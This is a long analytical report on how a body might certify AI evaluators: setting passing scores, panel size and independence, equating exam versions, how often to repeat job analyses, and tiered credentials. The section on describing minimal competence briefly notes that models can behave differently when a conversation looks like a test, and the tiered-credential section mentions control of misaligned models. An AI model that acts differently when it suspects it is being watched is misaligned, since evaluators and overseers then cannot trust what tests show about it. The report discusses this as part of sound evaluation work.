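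Even the same panel can change its recommended passing score considerably. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* describes a panel for South Korea's medical licensing exam, whose members judged whether a borderline candidate would get each question right. Over five rounds, their recommendation fell from 217 of 320 questions (67.8 per cent) to 198 (61.9 per cent), and their opinions converged. That convergence doesn't show that 198 was the better score. In *Insights into the Angoff method*, Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) simulated 4,900 panels with a correct score fixed in advance. Agreement among panellists explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how close panels came to that score. A second round made almost no difference to accuracy when panellists saw each other's judgements but no candidates' results.

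The bookmark method replaces hundreds of separate estimates with one decision. The organisers print the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest. Each panellist places a bookmark at the first question that a borderline candidate would have less than a 67 per cent chance of answering correctly. The passing score is not the number of questions before the bookmark. An analyst uses a statistical model that puts candidates' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest such model, a candidate has a 67 per cent chance when

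ability − difficulty = ln(0.67 ÷ 0.33) ≈ 0.71

If the last question before the bookmark has a difficulty of 0.50, the borderline candidate's ability is therefore about 1.21. The analyst then calculates what someone of that ability would score on the whole exam. Panellists find placing a bookmark easier than estimating a probability for each question, but the organisers can't order the questions by difficulty until enough people have answered them. The first exam for AI evaluators would have no response data unless the certifying body ran a trial.

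In the borderline-group method, judges pick out real candidates whose skills they consider borderline, without knowing their exam scores. That group's median score becomes the passing score. Judges don't have to imagine a borderline candidate, but they must have seen the candidates' work, and few candidates are borderline. Suppose 60 AI evaluators sit an exam and judges place six of them on the borderline, with scores of 58, 61, 66, 69, 73 and 80. The passing score would be 67.5, the midpoint between 66 and 69. Zieky and Perie would see a spread this wide as a sign that the method was not working. In a small field, the judges might also be the candidates' employers or competitors.

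The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of panel. In one comparison Bandaranayake reports, two older methods gave passing scores of 49 and 68 per cent on the same exam. Some bodies therefore also consider how many candidates would fail. In the Hofstee method, which the nurse anaesthetists' board uses alongside Angoff's, panellists state the lowest and highest passing scores and failure rates they could accept. The final score is a compromise between those limits and the candidates' actual results. This can prevent an absurd outcome, but panellists need some idea of what failure rate would be reasonable, and AI evaluation has no earlier exam to base that on. The method is also hard to reconcile with the 1999 edition of the testing *Standards*, which Cizek and colleagues quote as warning against adjusting the passing level to control how many people pass.

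### How many panellists it takes

*Standard setting, a comparison of two methods* lists recommendations for panels of 5 to 10, 10 to 15 and 5 to 30 judges. A larger panel can set the passing score more precisely, as an invented example shows. Five AI evaluators use the Angoff method on an exam of 100 questions and arrive at passing scores of 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 6.3, so the standard error of the mean is 6.3 ÷ √5, or 2.8. For a panel this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from about 62 to 78. A panel of twenty with the same spread would have a standard error of 1.4 and an interval from about 67 to 73.

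A candidate who scores 68 fails if the body adopts the first panel's recommendation. Five other experts from the same pool might well have recommended 66, and the candidate would have passed with the same answers. The choice of panel can change the result for many candidates. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 8, about 95 per cent of candidates pass with a passing score of 62, and about 35 per cent with a passing score of 78. With twenty panellists the range of passing scores is narrower, but the pass rate would still vary from 84 per cent to 60 per cent.

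Luck in the choice of questions also affects candidates near the passing score. Someone who could answer 70 per cent of all possible questions would usually score between 61 and 79 on a random set of 100. The certifying body could lower the passing score by one standard error, to about 67, to protect borderline candidates from a panel that happened to be too strict, but it would then certify more people who fall short of the standard.

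Larger panels bring diminishing returns. Shulruf and colleagues found little gain beyond 15 to 20 judges unless the exam was very short. They also cite an earlier study in which it took at least 87 judges to keep the likely error within one question. In the invented example, the same precision would take more than 150. A certifying body for AI evaluators is unlikely to assemble that many experts, so it would have to accept a margin of error of several points.

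This margin shows only how much the recommendation would vary if the body drew another panel from the same pool. If most people in that pool share a mistaken idea of what a borderline evaluator can do, every panel drawn from it will tend to repeat the mistake, and the margin will be no wider.

### Keeping the score equally demanding

Certifying bodies write new versions of an exam so that candidates can't memorise the old ones. No two versions are equally difficult, so a body must adjust its original passing score for each later version, using a statistical procedure called equating. In a common design, two groups of candidates take different versions that share some questions. The shared questions show how the groups differ in ability, and the rest of the difference in scores must come from differences in the exams' difficulty.

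Bandaranayake gives an example from the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons. Candidates averaged 56.7 per cent on one exam, against 59.4 over the previous four years. But on 162 questions from earlier exams they averaged 62.5, while the previous candidates had averaged 60.5. The new group was therefore stronger and should have scored about 2 points higher on an exam of the usual difficulty. Since they scored 2.7 points lower, the new exam was 4.7 points harder, and the college reduced its passing score from 65 per cent to 60.3.

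Equating can carry a passing score forward accurately even if the original score was arbitrary, so the adjusted score was only as valid as the 65 per cent it started from. The college had set that figure without a panel judging what a borderline surgeon could do. Each question had five options, so the college assumed that a candidate who knew nothing would score 20 per cent. It took the midpoint between 20 and 100, which is 60, and added 5.

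The calculation also assumes that the shared questions are as difficult as they used to be. Suppose AI evaluators must score 70 to pass, and a new group is exactly as able as the last one. Their exam is 4 points harder, so their average is 4 points lower, and the passing score should fall to 66. But the shared questions cover a testing technique that evaluators no longer use, and the new candidates, who never learned it, score 6 points lower on them. The analyst concludes that the new group is 6 points weaker. Since their exam average fell by only 4 points, the analyst also concludes that the new exam is 2 points easier and raises the passing score to 72. Competent people who score between 66 and 71 therefore fail.

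The passing score can also fall too far. If the answers to shared questions leak, or a specialist's trick becomes common knowledge, new candidates look abler than they are. Analysts can spot one question that has become unusually hard or easy by comparing it with the other shared questions. They are much less likely to notice when most of the shared questions drift in the same direction, as they might if a whole family of testing techniques went out of use. Replacing the outdated questions leaves fewer to compare the groups with. If enough of the content changes, the old and new versions may no longer be similar enough to equate. *Educational Measurement (2026)*, a standard reference work, reserves the word "equating" for alternate forms of a single test and calls the comparison of distinct tests "linking".

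Equating also needs candidates, and its accuracy depends on how they are sampled. Bramley simulated it on two tests of 60 marks each, with 90 people taking each test. When he drew them at random from a large population, the equated passing score fell within one mark of the correct one 61 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on where the passing score was set. When he drew them from three schools per test, the figure dropped to about 52 per cent. Candidates for an AI evaluators' exam would probably resemble the second case, because many would come from a few employers and have learned the same habits.

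Small programmes have several ways to adjust scores between test versions, which is called equating, when few people take the test. *Small-Sample Equating by the Circle-Arc Method* (Livingston and Kim, 2008) proposed fixing in advance the two ends of the curve that converts scores between versions, so that the data have to supply only one point in the middle. *Methods of Linking With Small Samples in a Common-Item Design* (2009) tested this approach with as few as 10 people taking the new version and found it the most accurate of the methods compared, particularly for higher scores. *The biggest equating study in the world ever* favoured other techniques for groups of 100 or fewer, so specialists have not settled on a best one. Skipping equating can also change how many people pass. *Equating in small-scale language testing programs* (2017) applied seven methods to a university's English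 test, and fewer students qualified with each of them than without equating.

Another solution is to have a panel set a new passing score for every version. In Bramley's simulation, experts whose judgements correlated 0.6 with the true difficulties came within one mark of the correct score about half the time, which is about as accurate as equating with candidates from three schools. That comparison favoured the experts, because Bramley assumed they would get the average difficulty right and misjudge only individual questions. A body can also choose questions for each version so that experts' estimates give every version nearly the same passing score. Carlson and Smith tried this in *Using Judgmental Estimates of Item Difficulty to Assemble Test Forms* (1995).

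Panels avoid the problem of outdated shared questions, since nobody has to compare this year's candidates with last year's. For AI evaluators they are probably the more practical choice, at least at first. But each new panel introduces its own error, and a lenient panel in autumn could follow a strict one in spring. Frequent panels also take a lot of the experts' time, since fifteen people meeting for two days use 30 working days for each version of the exam.

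### Where the experts would come from

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire, citing a 2025 paper by Groves, Winecoff and Bogen. It also cites later work by Bogen and others, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees and warned of an ideological "monoculture" in how both groups think about risk. Kalkar and her colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so they know the field well but have a stake in how it develops.

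The shortage looks even worse given the number of roles to fill. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A credential covering all those roles would need panellists who understood each one.

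The same experts would also have to do the other work behind the exam. Suppose a certifying body wants 12 people to list the tasks, 10 to write questions, 10 to review them and 15 to set the passing score. If nobody serves twice, it needs 47 people even before the survey of practitioners. Anyone who has studied the questions cannot fairly sit the exam soon afterwards, so the body would also delay certifying some of the best people in the field. Letting the same people serve on several panels would save effort, but nobody else would then check the original group's idea of the job.

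The overlap with AI companies may grow. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their offices, with access similar to employees'. Panels need people with first-hand experience of evaluating advanced models, and this could produce more of them. But Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

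### Whether such a panel can be independent

A panellist for this exam does not judge any particular company's model, so the temptation is less direct than in an audit, but it still exists. An AI company that must find auditors quickly may prefer a low passing score, and it might also want certified evaluators to share its staff's view of what counts as a thorough test. An established evaluation firm could gain from a high score that keeps out competitors. These interests may partly cancel out on a balanced panel, but the certifying body can't count on that.

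Mixed panels are the most common remedy. In the simulation by Shulruf and colleagues, panels of about 15 with varied expertise came closest to the correct score. But the researchers had assumed that experts are stricter than novices, so it is unsurprising that mixing the two gave a moderate result. Evidence from real panels is inconsistent. Bandaranayake cites one study in which teachers who wrote the questions expected too much of students, and his own study of a medical school, in which judges were more lenient in their own discipline than outsiders were. A certifying body therefore can't predict whether insiders will be strict or lenient on an AI evaluators' exam.

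A mixed panel also needs people who differ in ways that affect their judgements. If 10 of 15 panellists learned the same habits at the same few companies, and those habits lower their totals by 6 points, the panel's average falls by 4. Doubling the panel in the same proportions would still leave the average 4 points lower. Financial auditors, statisticians and hospital security specialists would bring more variety, though they may have little idea how a borderline technical tester would handle a question about elicitation. They could contribute more to the description of the borderline candidate, where experience of what goes wrong in practice matters more than knowledge of a particular technique.

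Disclosing interests takes little effort, and Kalkar and colleagues go further for audits. They endorse a rule that people who hold shares in a company, or whose close relatives do, should not evaluate it. A certifying body could apply the same rule to panellists with shares in any AI developer. Because many experts in the field have worked for developers, this might exclude a large part of the pool and leave a panel too small to set a precise passing score. The rule also would not address bias from shared beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues call for more research on how to gauge political or ideological conflicts.

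International panels would widen the pool, but foreign members may have little influence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who did what in three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of its running a model. An Angoff panel is more equal in that every member's total counts the same in the average, but the organisers still choose the questions, draft the description of the borderline candidate and decide whether to accept the result. To give foreign members real influence, a certifying body would have to share those decisions too.

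Published ratings would let outsiders check the panel's work. Zieky and Perie advise organisers to record the judges' qualifications, their ratings at every stage and the reasons for any later adjustment. The researchers who studied the Korean panel released its members' raw responses. Critics could compare panellists who have ties to AI companies with those who don't, and compare everyone's estimates with candidates' later results. The first comparison would reveal little on a small panel unless the difference was large: with groups of 7 and 8 and the same spread as in the invented example, only a gap of about 7 points or more could be distinguished from chance. Panellists would also be hard to keep anonymous in so small a field, so some might be less frank.

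None of these remedies would make a panel independent of the industry while most of the experts work in it. Published ratings seem the most useful of the four, because they let people outside the panel check for bias rather than assume it. The body that adopts the score needs less technical knowledge than the panel, so it would be easier to staff with people who have no ties to AI companies, and it could refuse a recommendation that the panel could not explain.

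### Describing the minimum when experts disagree

An independent panel would still have to agree on what a borderline candidate is like. *Angoff anchor statements*, a critique of the method, argues that panellists who picture different borderline candidates are in effect rating different groups of people. Small changes of wording matter, such as whether panellists consider what a candidate "would" or "should" answer.

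AI evaluators disagree about methods as well as wording. Models can behave differently when a conversation looks like a test or seems to be with an AI company's employee. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators therefore can't trust testing environments alone and must find ways to observe a model without the model detecting it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit AI lab Transluce, objected that reviewing a random sample of a model's ordinary conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Suppose an exam question describes a suspicious test result, and the answer key gives examining real conversations as the correct next step. A panellist who shares Steinhardt's doubts might expect good evaluators to choose another answer, and so give a low estimate that reflects the dispute about method more than the question's difficulty.

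However, people who disagree about which evaluation is best may still agree that a particular one is bad. Chiodo and Steinhardt would presumably both reject an evaluator who reported a model's score without checking whether the model had looked up the answers, or who tuned prompts on the same tasks that produced the final result. A panel could define minimal competence mainly as avoiding such errors and leave disputed methods out of the scored questions. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for evaluations, separating the criteria that evaluators can already verify from those that still lack reliable ways to measure them. An exam limited in this way would do little to identify who can judge whether a model's good behaviour in a test will continue outside it.

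Before issuing any credentials, a certifying body could test how far the agreement extends by recruiting two panels from opposing schools of thought. Each panel would write its own description of the borderline evaluator and set a passing score for the same questions. With 15 people on each panel and the spread in the invented example, a gap of up to about 5 points between the two scores could be due to chance. A larger gap would suggest that a candidate's result depended on which school had more seats on the panel.

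## The case for repeating the job analysis more often

The most conservative response to a fast-changing job is to keep using job analysis but repeat it more often. On this view, a job analysis describes AI evaluators' work well at the time of the survey, and the problem is relying on it for years afterwards. A certifying body that surveyed evaluators every year and quickly updated its exam from the results would still have a documented reason for every question. It would not have to invent a new kind of assessment or persuade accreditors to recognise one. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies requires only that a body repeat its analysis often enough to reflect current practice, so a yearly cycle would satisfy its rules.

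The usual recommendation is to repeat a job analysis only every five to seven years, according to *Job Analysis 2.0* (2020) by HumRRO, a US research organisation that carries out job analyses. HumRRO doubts that this suits every job, because some jobs, and some duties within a job, change much faster than others. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) already makes an exception for information technology jobs. In *Job Analysis*, it suggests that agencies review these jobs at least once a year and then decide whether a new analysis is needed. AI evaluation would presumably belong in the same group.

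### How often certifying bodies update their exams

Few certifying bodies update their exams every year. NCSBN's *The Life Cycle of the NCLEX Test Plan* describes a three-year cycle for the US nursing exams. NAMSS, which certifies the hospital staff who check doctors' credentials, has a cycle of five to seven years. NREMT's draft policy, *Practice Analysis*, sets a four-year cycle for emergency medical workers. The National Healthcareer Association starts a new analysis "when needed". In computing, the security association ISC2 (2024) has a cycle of about three years, as does the IT trade body CompTIA, according to its *Exam Development, Launch, and Retirement* (2024). Microsoft, whose exams cover work with its own products, including cloud services, has the shortest cycle of these. According to a Microsoft post on a Texas State University website, it reviews the job analysis every year.

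| Body | Interval | Survey to live exam | Provision for early revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSBN | 3 years | 24 months | None given |
| NAMSS | 5 to 7 years | 16 to 19 months | None given |
| NREMT | 4 years | Not given | None given |
| NHA | No fixed interval | Not given | New analysis whenever needed |
| ISC2 | About 3 years | Not given | Earlier analysis if the field shifts; short surveys every two months |
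| CompTIA | About 3 years | Not given | None given |
| Microsoft | 1 year | Not given | Review of exam objectives every two months |

The evidence behind an exam becomes older than the interval between job analyses. NCSBN surveys nurses in April and drafts a test plan by October. Regulators comment the following January, NCSBN's members vote in August, and its board approves a passing standard in December. The exam goes live the next April, two years after the survey. The current plan runs from April 2026 to March 2029, according to NCLEX's *Test Plans*, so the last nurses to take that exam will answer questions weighted by a survey from 2024. This probably does little harm in nursing, where the broad categories of work hardly change.

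At NAMSS, most of the delay comes after the job analysis. NAMSS surveyed practitioners and approved the exam's specifications in May 2023, but first used those specifications in autumn 2024. A body for AI evaluators that followed this pattern could survey practitioners twice as often, and the results would still take more than a year to reach the exam.

ISC2 has more ways to react quickly, but it seldom uses its power to revise exams early. Its analysis consists of a workshop, a survey and a second workshop, and each step takes six to nine months. Between analyses, surveys every two months are meant to catch new tools. Yet ISC2's *Changes to CISSP Exam Weighting* (2023) gives effective dates of May 2021 and April 2024 for successive outlines of its best-known exam, almost three years apart. Security Magazine's *(ISC)² Refreshes its Cloud Security Certification Exam* (2019) reported that ISC2's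 cloud security exam went from 2015 to 2019 before its first update.

NREMT's reasoning is more useful for AI evaluators than its four-year interval. The main guidelines for emergency heart care have changed about every five years, so a four-year cycle picks up each revision reasonably soon. A certifying body for AI evaluators should likewise find out what changes their work, and repeat the job analysis slightly more often than those changes occur. No job analysis could keep up with every new model, since leading companies release several a year, but many new models don't change the evaluator's tasks.

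### Why the delay matters more than the interval

A simple model shows how much a faster calendar could achieve. Suppose that half of an exam's questions about testing techniques go out of date every 12 months. A question counts as current if evaluators still do what it describes and the answer key is still right. If *D* is the number of months from survey to live exam, and *U* is the number of months the exam stays in use, the average share of technique questions that are current is

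12 ÷ (*U* × ln 2) × 2^(−*D*/12) × (1 − 2^(−*U*/12))

With a delay of 12 months and 36 months of use, 50 per cent of the technique questions are current on the first day, 6 per cent on the last and 21 per cent on average. Other questions, such as those on statistical uncertainty, may never go out of date. If they make up 70 per cent of the exam, about 76 per cent of the whole exam is current on average (70 + 0.3 × 21). These rates are invented, but they can be used to compare calendars. The table gives the average for technique questions alone.

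| Survey to live exam | 36 months in use | 24 months in use | 12 months in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| 12 months | 21% | 27% | 36% |
| 6 months | 30% | 38% | 51% |
| 3 months | 35% | 45% | 61% |

Cutting a month from the delay raises the average more than cutting a month from the exam's period of use. Reducing the delay by 9 months, from 12 to 3, raises the average from 21 to 35 per cent. Replacing the exam every year instead of every three years has almost the same effect, but it cuts 24 months from the period of use and requires the body to produce three times as many exams. The delay matters more because it ages every question before anyone sits the exam, whereas replacing the exam sooner removes only the last months of use, when the questions are most out of date. However often the body replaces the exam, the average cannot exceed 50 per cent with a 12-month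 delay, or 25 per cent with the nurses' 24-month delay.

For the whole exam, a yearly cycle raises the average only from 76 to 81 per cent, and also cutting the delay to three months raises it to 88. Even modest gains matter, because outdated questions can decide who passes. Suppose an exam has 100 questions with four options each and a fixed passing score of 70. An evaluator who knows the answers to 85 per cent of the current questions, and guesses at the outdated ones, can expect to score 76 on launch day and 68 on the last day, three years later. From about the nineteenth month she would be more likely to fail than to pass, although she is just as able. In practice she would probably buy a study guide and memorise the outdated answers, which would get her through the exam but teach her things she should not do.

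The ordinary calendar, with a 12-month delay and three years of use, is less of a problem if techniques last longer. With a half-life of 24 months, 44 per cent of technique questions are current on average while the exam is in use. With a half-life of six months, the figure is 6 per cent, and even a yearly exam with a three-month delay reaches only 38 per cent. The model also leaves out new tasks that the exam doesn't cover, which makes every calendar look better than it is, especially the slow ones.

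### Checking an old analysis and forecasting a new one

A body can check whether an analysis has gone out of date without repeating all of it. *A Systematic Approach for Assessing the Currency ("Up-to-Dateness") of Job-Analytic Information* (Bobko, Roth and Buster, 2008) is devoted to this problem. Dennis Doverspike, writing in 2015 for IPMA-HR, an association of public-sector personnel managers, recommended confirmatory studies by email or short online survey, ideally whenever an organisation plans a new round of testing. Before a workshop planned for February 2026, ISC2 asked everyone who holds its ISSEP, a specialist security credential, to review the existing exam outline (*Calling All ISSEP Certification Holders*, 2025).

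A check for AI evaluators might ask 40 practitioners which of the listed tasks they had performed in the past six months and what important work the list left out. The second question is essential because people who only rate an old list cannot report tasks missing from it. The body could also commit in advance to a new analysis whenever more than 10 per cent of the exam questions were based on tasks no longer in use, which would make it harder to put off an expensive revision. In the model above, however, an exam would reach this threshold seven months after its survey, before anyone had taken the exam.

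This is also a reason to analyse a job as experts expect it to become, as Schneider and Konz proposed in 1989. According to Singh's *Job analysis for a changing workplace*, the first six of their eight steps are an ordinary job analysis, with surveys of tasks and then of knowledge and skills. In the seventh, job holders, supervisors, managers and analysts discuss how the job is likely to change, and in the eighth they revise the tasks and skills to match. The exam could then give some weight to tasks that nobody performs yet.

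Government agencies have tried such methods. Gast and Vaughn (2012), in *Strategic Job Analysis*, describe how US Customs and Border Protection traced changes in a job over the previous five years before predicting the next five. Their lessons mostly concern the organisation, including resistance from staff and experts and the need for support from senior leaders. They also cite the Transportation Security Administration, which combined ordinary and future-oriented analysis to set requirements for its new workforce of security screeners. AI evaluation is in a similar position because the work is still taking shape.

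Nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are. Schneider and Konz asked whether experts could validly predict the future of a job, and who would do it best. Almost two decades later, Singh still listed the method's validity as an unanswered question. In HumRRO's study of architects, experts estimated the year in which each of a series of forecasts would come true, so their forecasts can at least be checked. They expected the fundamentals of architects' work to change slowly and the tools to change fast. A body for AI evaluators could keep dated forecasts like these and learn over time whose predictions to trust. It also would not need to look five years ahead, because with a 12-month delay and a new exam each year, the middle of each exam's life comes 18 months after the survey.

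Singh reports that Cronshaw and Schalm would add general skills to a job's requirements early, and specific technical skills only when the organisation is close to adopting the technology. A body could follow this rule to avoid failing candidates over techniques that never catch on.

### Reading the job from advertisements

Surveys and workshops are slow partly because busy people have to take part in them. Job advertisements already exist in large numbers, and software can read them every month. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, built tools that match 155 million US advertisements to the tasks in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. O\*NET's own surveys average only 71 observations per occupation. The tools did well in the researchers' tests on new data, but they can make mistakes. For a sample barista advertisement,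 they correctly identified preparing hot drinks and restocking shelves, but also listed determining packaging requirements and assigning duties to project personnel, neither of which the advertisement mentions.

Matching advertisements to an existing list cannot reveal tasks missing from the list, which is a serious drawback for a new occupation. Meisenbacher and Norlander (2026), in *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks*, built the list from the advertisements instead. They searched 32 million advertisements for sentences containing any of 590 AI terms and kept about 251,000 sentences from advertisements with at least three matches. Software grouped similar sentences, a small language model named each group, and the software then sorted the groups into broader ones. Strict filtering covered AI skills better than feeding in everything, because some AI terms have other meanings.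 For example, "torch" is the name of a software library but also appears in advertisements for welders. The researchers evaluated their lists with automatic measures and ratings by language models, so a certifying body would still have to ask practitioners whether such a list describes their work.

Rawat (2026), in *Noise Is Signal*, looked for entirely new occupations in 84,988 job advertisements from late 2022 to late 2024. Sorting software usually discards advertisements that resemble few others. Rawat scored small groups of these discarded advertisements on criteria including how similar the advertisements were, how fast the group grew and whether it appeared on several job sites. Human judges recognised 77 per cent of the groups above a cut-off score as real emerging occupations, but about a third of all the groups they recognised fell below it. One group contained 87 advertisements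 for AI safety and alignment work, including red-teaming and model evaluation. O\*NET has no code for this occupation, and its search results for "AI safety researcher" included animal breeders.

A body that certifies AI evaluators can learn at least as much from Rawat's failures. Two groups looked new because employers had adopted fashionable terms, but the duties matched those of existing machine learning engineers. A body that relied on advertisements could rewrite its exam when only the vocabulary had changed. Small samples also make it hard to distinguish real change from chance. If half of 87 advertisements mentioned a task in one quarter, only a shift of about 15 percentage points in the next quarter would be large enough to do so.

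The choice of language model also affects accuracy. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which draws monthly readings from 750 million Chinese job advertisements, compared how well 14 models scored tasks and job requirements on scales such as how much of the work an AI model could do. The most accurate model was also the most expensive, and the cheapest made errors 50 to 100 per cent larger. A body for AI evaluators could easily afford the most accurate model because it would have so few advertisements to process.

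Employers write job advertisements to attract applicants, and the advertisements seldom show how often a task comes up or how much harm doing it badly causes. A standards body can use them as a sign that the work may have changed and that it should ask practitioners, but it cannot get from them the ratings that a blueprint needs.

### Credentials already on sale

Commercial bodies already sell credentials for related work. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers one in AI audit to people who hold an established audit credential, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, certifies people in AI governance. EXIN, an examination institute, sells a certificate called AI Security Professional, which has no prerequisites. Its syllabus is mainly about defending AI systems, but it includes threat modelling and red-teaming, which evaluators also need.

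EXIN's sales pitch is that older security certifications leave a gap because their designers wrote them before attacks on AI systems became an everyday concern. That may be partly right, but the gap may have as much to do with the exams' scope as with their age, because a general security exam has room for only a few questions on AI, however often its owner revises it.

EXIN based its certificate on the OWASP AI Exchange, an open body of knowledge to which more than 165 practitioners have contributed. EXIN's announcement mentions no job analysis and no interval for updates. Contributors can revise the Exchange at any time, so a syllabus tied to it could change faster than one that depends on a survey. But a body of knowledge does not show how much each topic matters in the job, so it gives certifiers little basis for weighting topics in an exam.

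### What a faster calendar would cost

CompTIA estimates that each new exam takes about 5,000 hours of work and 30 to 45 experts. Developing a new exam every year would therefore take 15,000 hours over three years, compared with 5,000 on a three-year cycle. A large programme can absorb this. Nearly 330,000 people took the registered nurses' exam in 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's new to NCLEX?*. If 300 people a year sat an exam for AI evaluators, a yearly cycle would require nearly 17 hours of development for each candidate, compared with fewer than 6 on a three-year cycle. The money would have to come from high fees, a government or a foundation, and the hours from a small group of experts who also have evaluations to run.

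Practitioners may also tire of surveys. If there were 600 working AI evaluators and they responded at the same rate as the nurses, a survey would get 99 replies, and the body would survey the same people again the next year. Singh quotes Karen May's 1996 objection that "the more jobs change, the less value there is to gathering data", since the organisation will soon have to gather it again. A supporter of more frequent analysis could reply that most of the questionnaire need not be repeated. If 70 per cent of the tasks are stable, the yearly survey can cover the other 30 per cent and take about a third of the time. Doverspike adds that the elaborate formulas for ratings owe more to regulatory pressure than to research, and that simple methods would probably work as well. If NAMSS is typical, simpler calculations would save some time but would not shorten the delay much.

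Question writers would also have to produce new questions faster. A body with two versions of a 100-question exam, each with 30 questions on techniques, would lose about 30 of its 60 technique questions a year at the rate in the model. If a third of new questions failed in trials, it would need 45 drafts a year and enough people willing to try them out. Having fewer old questions to carry over would also make it harder to keep the passing score equally demanding.

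Part of the delay also serves candidates, who need notice of a new outline and time to take courses that training firms must first write. NCSBN tells nursing schools that revising a curriculum for minor changes in the test plan may not be practical. A body that cut the time from survey to exam to three months would have a more current exam, but many of its candidates would have prepared for the previous one. It could publish the new outline as soon as experts approve it and write the questions while candidates study, but some of the delay would remain.

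Every change of exam also treats some candidates differently from others. According to the *CNAMB Job Task Analysis FAQ* from CCI, which certifies nurses, the old version ends when the new one begins. Someone who fails shortly before the change has to take a different exam next time, while existing certificate holders need do nothing. CompTIA instead keeps the old exam available for at least six months, so two people can earn the same certification in the same week by passing different exams. This overlap takes up at least a sixth of a three-year cycle, but would take up at least half of a yearly one. Since CompTIA's certifications are valid for at least three years, current holders on a yearly cycle would between them have passed at least three different exams. Certificates could cheaply and honestly state the exam version, but buyers who already struggle to tell which evaluators are legitimate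 would then have to find out what had changed between versions.

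## The case for certifying lasting skills and renewing the rest

Statistics learned twenty years ago can still help an AI evaluator decide how far to trust a score on 50 tasks, while the program that runs those tasks may be a few months old. Repeating the whole job analysis every year treats both kinds of knowledge alike. The alternative is to split the credential, with a core certificate covering what changes slowly, such as experimental design, statistics, scepticism about evidence, independence and clear reporting. Holders add endorsements for particular risks and techniques, and each endorsement lapses unless renewed.

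Separating lasting skills from the rest could spare a certifying body much of the work of revising its exam more often. In the earlier model, 70 exam questions in 100 never went out of date. The body could move those 70 into the core exam, leave them largely alone for years, and spend its experts' time on the remaining 30. The saving depends on how much of an evaluator's work is stable, and 70 per cent was an invented figure.

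### A proposal for tiered credentials

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version of this for people who audit the leading AI companies. It calls for "durable goals but evolving practices" so that auditing standards don't fall behind AI. A goal describes in general terms what an audit should achieve, and a practice is a method suited to current AI systems. Checking that the tested model is the one on sale would be a goal. Comparing version numbers in a developer's test logs, as the auditor did in the hospital engagement, is a practice, and it would stop working if developers began to update their models continuously.

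They recommend a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program that would credential both individuals and organisations. Its foundational tier would cover AI systems, audit methodology and ethics. Individuals could then earn specialty endorsements. The suggested specialties are capability evaluation, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended), control (whether safeguards would contain a misaligned model), information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation based on their credentialed staff and quality management systems.

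In the hospital engagement, the tester would hold the foundational credential with an endorsement in capability evaluation, and the auditor might hold only the foundational credential. The security specialist, who knows hospital networks but little about auditing, could take part without the credential or an endorsement. Brundage and colleagues would let people without credentials fill limited roles such as technical analysis, partly so that newcomers can learn on the job. They also hope to recruit university researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills and would need only supplementary training. The arrangement eases the problem of whether a competency standard describes one person or three, because the three share a base and nobody has to master every specialty.

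To hold auditors accountable, the proposal makes a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work, and lets an oversight body revoke credentials. Revocation is especially important for the lasting skills, such as independence, because an exam can test whether a candidate knows what independence requires, but only her conduct can show whether she is independent.

The recommendation doesn't specify how long an endorsement would last, who would write the exams or how passing scores would be set. Its endorsements are also named after whole fields, such as cybersecurity. That name will still make sense in ten years, so without an expiry date someone could keep displaying an endorsement long after its content had changed. Brundage and colleagues are stricter about audit findings. They want auditors to publish findings with explicit assumptions and withdraw them automatically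 once those assumptions fail. A certifying body could apply the same rule to endorsements. For example, an endorsement in capability evaluation might state that it covers language models that work through text and software tools, and lapse when evaluators routinely have to test something else.

The proposal lists 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim, and several come from organisations whose staff would be candidates for these credentials. This makes it hard to judge how widely the proposal is supported.

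### The British consortium

Britain is building a similar structure in stages. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways of improving AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The options are to certify or register individuals, to certify the processes they use, or to accredit firms. The government chose to start with individuals because few technical standards exist for accrediting firms, and certifying a process might imply a consensus on best practice that does not exist. It also objected that process certification is static, which makes it hard for firms to update their services. A personal certificate can be just as static, although its holder can learn new methods before the next renewal.

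The government's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has one general standard of competence and commitment and a set of specialisms. The American-led proposal has a similar structure. Research by the government and the Alan Turing Institute partly supports this combination of general and specialist standards. In that research, all AI audit roles needed knowledge of risks and mitigations, regulatory and ethical compliance, and the relevant sector. Governance roles relied more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while technical roles relied more on a deeper understanding of complex AI systems. Firms mostly trained their auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

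A skill that every auditor needs may still become outdated. Every auditor has to know the relevant regulations, for example, and AI regulation is changing quickly. If a framework's core consists of whatever all roles have in common, parts of that core may go out of date as fast as any testing technique.

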